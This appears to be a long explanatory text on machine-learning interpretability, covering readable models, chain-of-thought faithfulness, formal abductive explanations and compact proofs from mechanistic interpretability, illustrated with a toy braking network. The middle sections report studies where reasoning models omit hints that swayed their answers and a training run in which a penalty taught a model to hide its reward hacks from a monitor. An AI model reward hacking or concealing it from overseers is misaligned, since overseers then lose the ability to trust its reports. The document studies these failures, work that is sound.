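The most obvious objection to readable rules is that they don't suit images and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a short rule about pixels doesn't help a reader. Rudin replies that developers should define readability separately for each field, and points to image classifiers with a prototype layer. Such a network learns typical parts of each kind of bird, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and classifies a new photograph using a weighted sum of how closely its parts resemble them. She reports accuracy close to that of the ordinary networks these were built from.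 The model really does compute this sum, but the layers underneath, which determine what counts as a resemblance, are as unreadable as before. A person who sees two matching heads can't tell whether the network matched the beak, the colour or the lighting. Babic and colleagues are more pessimistic. They say that for models trained on text and images, a simple model that performs equally well is hard to find and in some cases may not exist.

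The same difficulty would affect a real car. The braking rule is readable because somebody has already described the situation with s, p and w. If p comes from a camera, a large network has to compute it from pixels, and the rule can't show when that network is wrong.

Another objection is that an accurate rule list may be too long to follow. Rudin answers that each decision can have a short explanation even if the model runs to several pages. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The bank needs to show a rejected applicant only the condition that applied to them. This works for loans because, in her example, nobody has to justify an approval. It works less well for a car with several hundred separate conditions for braking. One condition would explain why the car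 stopped, but someone it hit would want to know why it didn't stop, and the explanation would be that none of the conditions held. An engineer looking for a missing requirement would also have to read the whole list.

Readable models also take more work to produce. The program that found the three rules, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

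where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Finding the best list is a hard search problem in general, though CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, confirm that models optimised for sparse structure take significantly longer to train. Rudin's view is that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed decision about someone's health or liberty, which seems right for a brake that a manufacturer will install in a million cars.

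### How much accuracy does readability cost?

Before 2026, the evidence mostly supported Rudin. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies. In the first, which compared models on 16 drug-research tasks, readable models were less accurate by a limited amount. The second looked at public-policy problems and found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy.

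Many recent comparisons use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each input, often with some surfaces for pairs of inputs, and adds up the results. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs ranked above XGBoost, a popular black box, but below other black boxes on a collection of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a readable additive model.

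The broadest figures come from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets in table form. One of its measures is improvability, which *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given method's. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the late October 2026 results, in which improvability is 38.7% for a linear model, 16.4% for EBM, 15.9% for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 4.4% for the best foundation model, a large network pretrained on other tables. If the best method made 100 errors on a dataset, these percentages would correspond to about 163, 120, 119 and 105 errors for the four methods.

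Random forests were among the black boxes Rudin had in mind in 2018, and EBM still performs about as well as they do. Her claim therefore still holds for the models it was originally about, but the newest models perform better than EBM. An average over 51 datasets can't show whether there is a gap on any particular problem. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently better than the others on classification tasks. A developer who tries only one readable method and finds it inadequate has therefore learned little about how much performance a readable model has to give up.

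EBM's readability is also debatable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces such models learn are so irregular that practitioners can't meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a simple hump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs and came close to the accuracy of those with pairs.

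Some researchers prefer to keep the black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations into predictors and finds that, on its datasets, their predictions come close to the black box's, so a user loses little of what a readable model would have shown. Rudin's race example counters this argument by showing that an explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them.

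### Does written reasoning drive the answer?

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, computing each one from all the text before it. When the model writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, its final answer can therefore depend on what it wrote. For some problems the answer must depend on the written reasoning, because the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can perform before producing a token. Writing down intermediate results allows a longer calculation, much as paper does for a person doing long division.

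On easier questions, the network may reach an answer internally before it writes anything, and then write reasoning that leads to that answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites evidence that this happens. The written reasoning may also leave out something that influenced the answer.

Some tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four that Lanham and colleagues developed:

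- ask for the answer without any reasoning;
- insert a mistake into the reasoning;
- reword it without changing the meaning;
- replace it with meaningless filler.

If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake or a page of filler, the model probably didn't need the text. The text could still be accurate, because the network may have gone through the same steps internally. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that another group corrupted individual steps and found that the changes stopped affecting the answer about 70–85% of the way through. The model may simply have reached its answer by then, just as a person may keep writing after finishing a calculation.

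Other tests check whether the written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that one option is correct, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned the hint at rates that were often below 20%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates for 12 models with published parameters, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, with 69.7% overall. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

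A second way of scoring gave an average of 82.6%, because the result depends on what counts as mentioning a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about this problem. A model therefore has no single faithfulness percentage. It's safer to conclude that models often leave out something that changed their answer, and that how often they do so depends heavily on the model, the hint and the scorer.

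A third approach, described in *Position* (2026), is to change the factors described as decisive in the model's written reasoning and check whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implies. The introduction describes the same kind of test for the car's message about the wet road. *Position* suggests training models to pass such tests. This might make their reasoning more faithful, but it would also make the tests less independent as evidence of faithfulness.

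### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

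*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Over the same period, features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen the drop and thought the penalty was working. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

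This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. But in a similar run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the grading process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A language model can learn to change what it writes and go on behaving as before. A rule list doesn't have this weakness, because changing the rule changes what the car does.

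Reading the reasoning may become less useful for other reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". This technique lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence, which leaves less of it to read.

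### What written reasoning is evidence for

A model's written reasoning is stronger evidence when it admits misbehaviour than when it mentions none. If a model writes that it is going to fake a test result, an engineer has an excellent reason to examine the result, and can usually confirm the suspicion without relying on the text. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, but a monitor that treated the lack of any mention as proof of good behaviour would have missed the other 36.4%.

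When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, an omission from its written reasoning is stronger evidence that the omitted factor played no part. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative despite being unfaithful. A model that needs many written steps to carry out a complicated plan will have difficulty keeping the plan out of the text, but it can follow a professor's hint without mentioning it. How much an omission reveals therefore depends on how much the model can do internally, which engineers would need to measure again for each new model.

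Reasoning can also support an answer without being faithful. If an engineer checks a model's written calculation of the car's stopping distance and finds no errors, the result is correct whether or not the model used those steps to reach it. But "I braked because the road was wet" is a claim about the model itself, so the engineer has to test it on the model.

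## Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can test the claim "I braked because the road was wet" on every possible input. In the encounter with s = 0.9, p = 0.8 and w = 0.5, if an engineer fixes the wetness at 0.5 and lets speed and proximity vary from 0 to 1, the car brakes for some values and not for others, so the wetness alone didn't determine the decision. If the engineer instead fixes speed and proximity at their original values and lets the wetness vary, the car always brakes, so a verifier can prove the explanation "I braked because s was 0.9 and p was 0.8".

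Logicians call this an abductive explanation. To define it, let D be the domain, the set of all encounters that the proof has to cover. A set S of inputs, such as speed and proximity, is sufficient for the decision in an encounter x if

for all x′ in D that agree with x on every input in S, the model makes the same decision on x′ as on x.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of inputs that would become insufficient if any one of them were left out. An ordinary neural network verifier can check whether a set S is sufficient, because sufficiency can be written as a specification whose precondition is that x′ agrees with x on S and whose postcondition is that the decision stays the same.

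### Freeing one input at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every input fixed at its actual value, which is sufficient but tells nobody anything. It then goes through the inputs in some order:

1. Free the input, so that it can take any value in the domain.
2. Ask a verifier whether the decision can now change.
3. If it can't, leave the input free. If it can, fix the input again and keep it in the explanation.

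On the braking network this takes three queries. With wetness free, the score is 0.5 + 0.1w, which is never below 0.5, so wetness can be left out of the explanation. With speed free as well, the score falls to −0.1 at s = 0 on a dry road, so speed must be kept. With proximity free instead of speed, the score falls to −1.0 at p = 0, so proximity must be kept too, and the explanation is speed and proximity.

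One pass is enough because freeing more inputs only gives the decision more ways to change. If the algorithm had to keep speed fixed when only wetness was free, it would still have to keep speed fixed after freeing other inputs.

The gradient gave speed a score of 0 for the same decision because it describes only the effect of slight changes. The abductive explanation shows that the brakes would have stayed off at some other speed. This is usually what people mean by "because", though the explanation doesn't show how much lower the speed would have had to be.

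The verifier has to be sound, or the explanation might not guarantee the decision. It doesn't have to be complete, because when it returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps the input in the explanation. The explanation is then still sufficient but may contain inputs it doesn't need.

### Several explanations for one decision

Suppose the car is moving slowly towards a distant obstacle on a dry road, with s = 0.1, p = 0.3 and w = 0. It doesn't brake, and this decision has two abductive explanations. One is proximity alone, because the car never brakes when p is 0.5 or less. The other is speed and wetness together, because at s = 0.1 on a dry road the car doesn't brake at any distance.

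The order in which the algorithm frees the inputs determines which explanation it finds. Freeing speed first leaves proximity as the explanation, while freeing proximity first leaves speed and wetness. The proximity explanation will probably reassure an engineer, since an obstacle that far away is no reason to brake. The other explanation exposes the car-park fault, because it means the car would not brake even with the obstacle at its bumper.

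The example also shows why the algorithm can't save time by testing each input separately and then freeing every input that passed. Freeing either speed or proximity alone can't change the decision, but freeing both can change it to braking.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why didn't it do something else?" It is a smallest set of inputs whose change could alter the decision while the others stay fixed. In the original encounter, the sets are speed alone and proximity alone. For the creeping car, they are speed with proximity and proximity with wetness. Unlike a counterfactual, a contrastive explanation names the inputs but doesn't have to give their new values.

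The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every abductive explanation shares at least one input with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the inputs in the contrastive explanation would alter the decision while those in the abductive explanation stayed fixed, which the abductive explanation rules out. The abductive explanations are the minimal sets that overlap all the contrastive ones, and vice versa. For the creeping car, the minimal sets that overlap both {speed, proximity} and {proximity, wetness} are {proximity} and {speed, wetness}, the two abductive explanations already found. Marques-Silva describes how programs use this relationship to list explanations of both kinds.

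### How far the other inputs may move

An abductive explanation depends on the domain as well as the network. Speed is part of the explanation for braking only because the car wouldn't brake at s = 0.3 or less on a dry road. If the manufacturer switched the network on only when s was at least 0.4, proximity alone would be a complete explanation.

For images, researchers usually let the free inputs move only a limited distance ε from their actual values. This version is called a distance-restricted explanation, and it turns each query into a question about local robustness, which existing verifiers are good at. The original encounter has a different explanation for each of these distances:

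- with ε = 0.2, the car brakes throughout, so the explanation is empty;
- with ε = 0.3, the explanation is proximity;
- with ε = 0.7, it is speed and proximity.

The empty explanation is a proof of local robustness. A small explanation may therefore mean that the decision depends on few inputs, or only that the inputs outside the explanation were allowed to vary only slightly.

Probabilistic explanations weaken the guarantee instead of restricting the domain, requiring only that the decision stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the free inputs vary at random. If proximity p is fixed at 0.8 and speed and wetness are equally likely to take any value, the car brakes 75% of the time, so proximity alone is an explanation at the 75% level but not at the 95% level. The percentage depends on how the inputs are assumed to vary, and real speeds are not spread evenly.

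Another variant, the inflated explanation, covers more cases by replacing exact values with ranges. For example, "s = 0.9 and p = 0.8", which covers only encounters with exactly those readings, can become "s is at least 0.6 and p is at least 0.6". This is the specification proved earlier for the braking network, so here the explanation of one decision is also a formal guarantee about many decisions.

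### Which models are easy to explain

How hard it is to find one abductive explanation depends mostly on how hard a single query is. For a decision tree the query is easy. A program checks whether the fixed inputs allow any path that leads to a different decision, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Marques-Silva also lists naive Bayes classifiers and monotone classifiers among the models with fast algorithms. The braking network's decision is monotone, since raising an input never turns the brakes off. The worst case is therefore that the free inputs are all 0 when the car brakes, and all 1 when it doesn't. Three runs of the network are enough to explain either decision.

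The problem is computationally hard for random forests, other tree ensembles and, perhaps surprisingly, rule lists. A rule in a list applies only if no earlier rule did, so a program may have to consider many combinations of those earlier rules. For ReLU networks, each query is NP-complete, and an image of 784 pixels needs 784 queries.

In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) argues that computationally hard problems can still be solvable in practice, because hardness concerns the worst case and modern logic solvers routinely settle formulas with millions of variables. He reports that formal explanations for random forests were faster to compute than heuristic ones. In a later survey, he acknowledges that medium and large neural networks have been a challenge since 2019.

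He also argues that readable models need these methods. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether the road is wet, and then brakes on both branches if p is above 0.6. The path for one encounter is "the road was wet and p was above 0.6", although the wetness made no difference. Real trees can contain any amount of this redundancy. Rudin's claim that a readable model supplies its own explanation therefore needs a qualification. The rule that fired is faithful to the model, but it may include conditions that didn't affect the decision. The deletion algorithm removes them quickly, at least for a tree.

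### From VeriX to FAME

VeriX, which Min Wu and colleagues published in 2023, applied the deletion algorithm to image classifiers, using distance-restricted explanations. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran VeriX on a small network for handwritten digits. It took about 700 seconds per image and kept an average of 472 of the 784 pixels in the explanation. On a network for traffic signs, it took about 26 minutes.

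Running the verifier on a smaller network can speed this up. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike and widen the smaller network's output into a range that always contains the original's output. If the decision can't change in the smaller network, it can't change in the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program tests it on the original network, and the pixel has to stay in the explanation if the decision changes there too. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the query.

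This cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors, a heuristic that samples altered inputs to find a set of input features that nearly always preserves the decision. Only 25% of its explanations for digits were sufficient, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small photographs. Some of these failures are to be expected, since Anchors is designed to preserve the decision only with high probability. It took less than a second for each digit.

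*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Airbus and other institutions, frees many pixels at once. It uses the linear bounds of a fast verifier to calculate how much of the decision's safety margin each pixel could use up. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and three pixels could use up at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. FAME can free the first two together but not all three. It then recalculates the bounds, which are now tighter, and looks for more pixels to free. Because these bounds are not exact, an optional last step passes the remaining pixels to VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX.

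| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, fully connected | 280 inputs, 14 s | 224 inputs, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 inputs, 57 s | 114 inputs, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 inputs, 56 s | 333 inputs, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 inputs, 185 s | 322 inputs, 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but in the third row they are larger. This can happen because both methods search for an explanation from which no input can be removed, which is not necessarily the one with the fewest inputs. FAME is much faster without the last step, taking 7 seconds instead of 185 on the convolutional traffic-sign network, and its average explanation there is just as small.

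Other researchers have sped up the search over the full domain. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tries interval arithmetic first and calls an exact solver only if that fails, which reduced the time by up to 89%. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) cuts the domain into pieces on which the network is simpler. This saved at best about 40% of the time, on deeper networks, and often slowed the search on smaller ones.

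### Which mistake would matter most?

VeriX and FAME protect a decision against every alternative, but some mistakes are worse than others. Reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, which could kill someone, is worse than reading it as "no passing". Wang and colleagues' tool, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous alternative. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for that alternative. Then it finds the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all change by up to ε without the classifier scoring the dangerous sign above the original one. Binary search finds this run in about 10 queries for 784 pixels.

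The result lists pixels that may change, not pixels that must stay fixed, so it is not an abductive explanation. It also doesn't rule out that the same changes could turn the stop sign into some third sign. ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit and 47 per traffic sign, far less than VeriX. Wang and colleagues misleadingly count its smaller sets as a further advantage. Fewer fixed pixels make an abductive explanation stronger, but a guarantee that covers changes to only 31 pixels is weaker than one that covers 300. They themselves note that ViTaX finds large sets when the classifier is robust.

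ViTaX also took about a minute per image on a digit classifier with 693,802 parameters, the largest network in these studies for which a parameter count is available. For networks of this kind, Wang and colleagues switched to CP-Star, a verification method from a paper on probabilistic robustness, so the guarantees for the larger networks are probably not strict proofs.

### Explaining confidence

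An abductive explanation guarantees the decision but not the model's confidence in it. Suppose again that the braking network runs only when s is at least 0.4. Proximity alone then explains the decision in the original encounter, where the score was 0.55, but the same explanation also covers an encounter at s = 0.4 on a dry road, where the score is 0.1.

Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, present a method for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. The method computes the lowest confidence the model could have in any case the explanation covers, rather than checking whether the decision can change. In one example about people's incomes, the model was 98% confident, but its five-input explanation guaranteed only 51% confidence. A different explanation with six inputs guaranteed 89%.

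The same happened on average with a spam filter that had 57 inputs. For one of its two classes, the filter's mean confidence was 92%, but ordinary explanations, which used about 13 inputs, guaranteed a confidence of only 52%. Raising the guarantee to 89% took about 19 inputs. Depending on the dataset and the class, between 1% and 34% of cases had a different explanation of the same size with a stronger guarantee. Someone who sees only the inputs can't tell how strong the guarantee is, so it makes sense to print the guaranteed confidence next to them.

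### Proofs from training examples

The proofs above all concern what the model does. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke and colleagues (2025) propose a proof that the answer itself is correct. Their explanation is a small set of training examples. It proves that a new case x has the label y if every rule in a known class H that makes at most b mistakes on those examples also labels x as y. The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to H and that at most b of the training examples are corrupted.

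Suppose the road is always dry and a straight line on a graph of speed against proximity separates the encounters that require braking from those that don't. Experts have labelled three training encounters "brake":

- s = 0.8, p = 0.7;
- s = 1, p = 0.8;
- s = 0.9, p = 1.

The point s = 0.9, p = 0.8 lies inside the triangle formed by the three examples. Any straight line that has all three corners on its braking side has the whole triangle on that side, so braking is the right decision. The engineer can show the three examples to anyone who asks for the reason, who can then check the argument without seeing the network. With d inputs instead of two, d + 1 examples are enough.

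If one label might be wrong, the engineer can supply two such triangles that share no corners. A rule that makes at most one mistake is right about every corner of at least one triangle, so it must still output braking. Blum and colleagues work out the worst-case size of the smallest proof for any class H and any number of corrupted examples.

The hard part is choosing H. Physics may supply the form of the true rule for a brake, but nobody knows a class for recognising pedestrians that is certain to contain the true rule and narrow enough to be useful. If H contained every possible rule, some would fit all the training examples and still give the new case the opposite label, so no set of examples could prove which label is right. Even with a suitable class, a case outside all the available triangles may have no proof.

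### What remains after the proof

An abductive explanation doesn't depend on assuming a true rule, but it can't show that the decision was right. In the fog example, the sensor reported p = 0.4 when the true value was 0.8, and the car didn't brake. The abductive explanation is proximity, because the network never brakes at p = 0.4. This explanation describes the network's behavior correctly, but the proximity value it relies on is wrong. An investigator can still use it to find the reading that mattered.

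Size is a more practical problem. Few people could take in a list of 224 pixels. Someone who sees them highlighted in a picture may conclude that the rest of the image is irrelevant. But in the FAME experiments on digits, the guarantee covered changes of only up to 0.05 in the remaining pixels, so erasing them might well change the answer. Marques-Silva accepts that explanations can be too large for people to understand and suggests probabilistic ones, which are easier to read but have a weaker guarantee.

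In the creeping car example, the larger of the two explanations was the one that exposed a fault. This is a counterexample to Boumazouza and colleagues' view that a smaller explanation is strictly better as long as it is sufficient. An engineer looking for faults would do better to ask for several explanations than for the shortest.

Another objection is that the proof covers inputs that could never occur. If the free pixels can take any values, most of the images are noise that no camera would produce, and the explanation may include some pixels only because of those images. Defenders reply that a program can learn from data which combinations are realistic and restrict the domain to those. This gives shorter explanations, but the guarantee then doesn't cover real inputs that the restriction wrongly excludes.

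A bug in the verifier could make an insufficient set of features look sufficient. Bassan and colleagues used CORA, one of the tools that reported false proofs in the 2025 competition, though this doesn't show that any of their explanations is wrong. Marques-Silva wants explanations to come with checkable certificates, and the first work on this covers only monotone classifiers.

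## Using knowledge of a network's internals to prove things about it

Computing an abductive explanation does not require knowing what any part of the network does, but that knowledge can save work. For example, the proof that the braking network brakes whenever s and p are both at least 0.6 took two cases before the network was rewritten as a rule and one line afterward. Some researchers hope to shorten proofs about larger networks by first working out what their parts compute.

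### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the reverse-engineering of trained networks. Researchers look for features, patterns of internal activity that stand for something a person can name, and circuits, parts of a network said to carry out one identifiable task. In the braking network, ReLU(s − p) is a feature that could be labelled "fast but still far off", and the two ReLUs together form a circuit that computes the smaller of s + p − 1 and 2p − 1 when s + p is above 1.

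*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes early successes with single neurons. In 2014, researchers found that the first layers of an image classifier respond to edges and later layers respond to more complicated patterns. A year later, others found neurons in text-processing networks that kept track of quotation marks and brackets.

Most neurons are harder to label. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains that in ordinary networks each neuron connects to thousands of others and most seem to do many distinct jobs. OpenAI therefore trained networks with far fewer connections. A more common approach is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label each feature by looking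 at the inputs that activate it. These labels describe the second network, so they apply to the first only to the extent that the second rebuilds its activity accurately.

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it, for instance with zeros or averages, and checking whether the behaviour remains. This is called ablation or patching.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

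In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network leads to shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions.

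The networks use a simple method. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weight. Given 10, 12, 30 and 31, it puts about 77% of the weight on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so the network outputs 31.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies for proving that a network's accuracy over all possible sequences is at least some number b. Each proof has a mathematical argument that holds for every network of the same design, and a calculation on one network's constants that produces b. Because the argument is short, they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

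Brute force runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million, and gives the exact accuracy. It requires no understanding at all.

The next strategy, the cubic proof, uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. A mixture of two smaller numbers can't distort the network's output more than the worse of the two would alone. To certify the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, the proof therefore only has to check sequences that have 40 as their largest number, end in 12 and contain at most one of 5 and 9. The number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the calculation is about four million times shorter. The proved accuracy drops by almost five percentage points because the network gets some sequences right that the proof can't certify.

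The other 100 strategies are shorter still and use more of the interpretation. For example, the weight a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last, so a proof can group all sufficiently small numbers and check only the worst case.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
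| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |

The last column counts the quantities that the interpretation does not specify and that must be calculated. For brute force there are 2^30 of these, one score for each of 64 possible answers on each of 2^24 sequences.

The averaging trick reduces the error that comes from letting a variable shared by two terms take a different value in each, which also happened when interval arithmetic was applied to the braking network. Before minimising, the trick moves the part of one term that depends mostly on the shared variable into the other term. This doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

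Understanding the network made proofs shorter in this experiment, but the shorter proofs gave less accurate bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound also tended to be better for networks that matched the interpretation more closely, so it partly measures how faithful the interpretation is. For four numbers, the shorter proof hardly matters because a computer can finish the brute-force one. For ten, brute force would have to check about 10^18 sequences, while the cubic proof would need only about six times as much computation as for four, according to its complexity formula. Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight into the networks.

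### Why small errors become large ones

Even a good interpretation leaves parts of a network unexplained. In an ordinary ablation test, researchers replace those parts with typical values and check how the network's behavior changes. But they have to use the worst values those parts could take in a proof, because the theorem must hold whatever the unexplained parts do.

These worst cases build up from layer to layer. Suppose each layer adds an unexplained error of up to 0.01 and can double any error that reaches it. The total is then at most 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. If the network's scores differ by only two or three points, a bound of 10.23 is true but rules out nothing, and researchers call it vacuous. Most of the errors may cancel out when the network runs, but this can't be used in a proof unless somebody can show why they cancel.

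Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in single-layer networks. To shorten the calculation, they replaced each of three tables of constants with a simpler approximation. Each approximation was close, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, further interpretation won't make these proofs both short and informative.

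A better understanding of a network still helps when it is available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams studying the same task whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They regard compact proofs as a promising way to compare such explanations. Wilson Wu and co-authors had already applied the idea to networks that learn group operations, a family of calculations that includes adding hours on a clock. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

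People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to rebuild the activity of many layers. The researchers tried the method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds for the whole model were vacuous, but the bounds for individual layers of one type were not.

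Much of the error arises because the proof treats features as if they acted separately, when several act on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total. Penalising such overlaps in training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still rebuilt the activity almost as well. This should make future proofs tighter, but it hasn't yet produced a useful bound for the whole model.

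*BlockCert* (2025) covers a much larger model, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces the model's blocks with extracted versions and bounds the difference between the two models' outputs, using a theorem that the proof checker Lean has verified. But the error figures used in the theorem are measured on a set of test prompts, and the limit on how much each block can magnify an error is partly assumed. The bound is therefore not guaranteed for prompts unlike those in the tests.

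### Circuits that provably match the network

One can try to prove that a circuit does what the network does, rather than that the network is accurate. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier for this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The usual automated search removes components one at a time, as long as the output hardly changes on some sampled inputs. Their method removes a component only if the verifier proves that the output stays within a tolerance δ for every input in a region.

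The braking network shows why testing a circuit on samples doesn't prove that it matches the whole network. Suppose the circuit keeps only ReLU(s + p − 1) and the constant −0.1, with the other terms set to 0. In the encounter with s = 0.9, p = 0.8 and w = 0.5, the circuit gives 0.6 and the network gives 0.55, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. When each reading changes by just 0.1, to s = 1, p = 0.7 and w = 0.4, the circuit still gives 0.6 but the network gives 0.34. Including the network's ReLU(s − p) term in the circuit reduces the difference to 0.1w, which never exceeds 0.1 for any input.

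Hadad and colleagues check this with an ordinary verifier. They place the network and the circuit side by side, feed both the same input and ask whether their outputs can ever differ by more than δ.

A second guarantee is that the circuit still matches the network when the components outside it take any values they could have on inputs from a region. Hadad and colleagues consider this guarantee because setting those components to 0 is arbitrary, and some of them may never be 0 in practice. The one-ReLU circuit fails this test too. At s = 1, p = 0.7 and w = 0.4, the outside components ReLU(s − p) and 0.1w are 0.3 and 0.04. Fixing the two components at these values for the original encounter lowers the circuit's output from 0.6 to 0.34.

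The whole network trivially matches itself, so a circuit is informative only if it is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality with a toy network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ + x₂, v₅ = x₁ + x₂, v₆ = x₂ + x₂,

where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The network adds all six together. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

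- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component it can't do without. The first five components qualify, because removing v₁ changes the output.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. This is true of v₁, v₂ and v₃ together, although removing both v₂ and v₃ would leave a working circuit.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it, as with v₂ and v₄.
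- It is cardinally minimal if no working circuit has fewer components. Here that circuit is v₁ alone.

One pass of the deletion algorithm was enough to find a subset-minimal abductive explanation, but it is not always enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. In the toy network, v₁ works alone, but adding v₂ breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if the circuit must meet both guarantees, the region for the outside components includes the region of inputs, and any combination of the allowed internal values is itself allowed.

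They tested the method on small image networks, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The components were neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. The table gives averages for the first guarantee over 100 circuits per method and network.

| Network | Components (sampling / proof) | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Time per circuit (sampling / proof) |
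| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s / 50 min |
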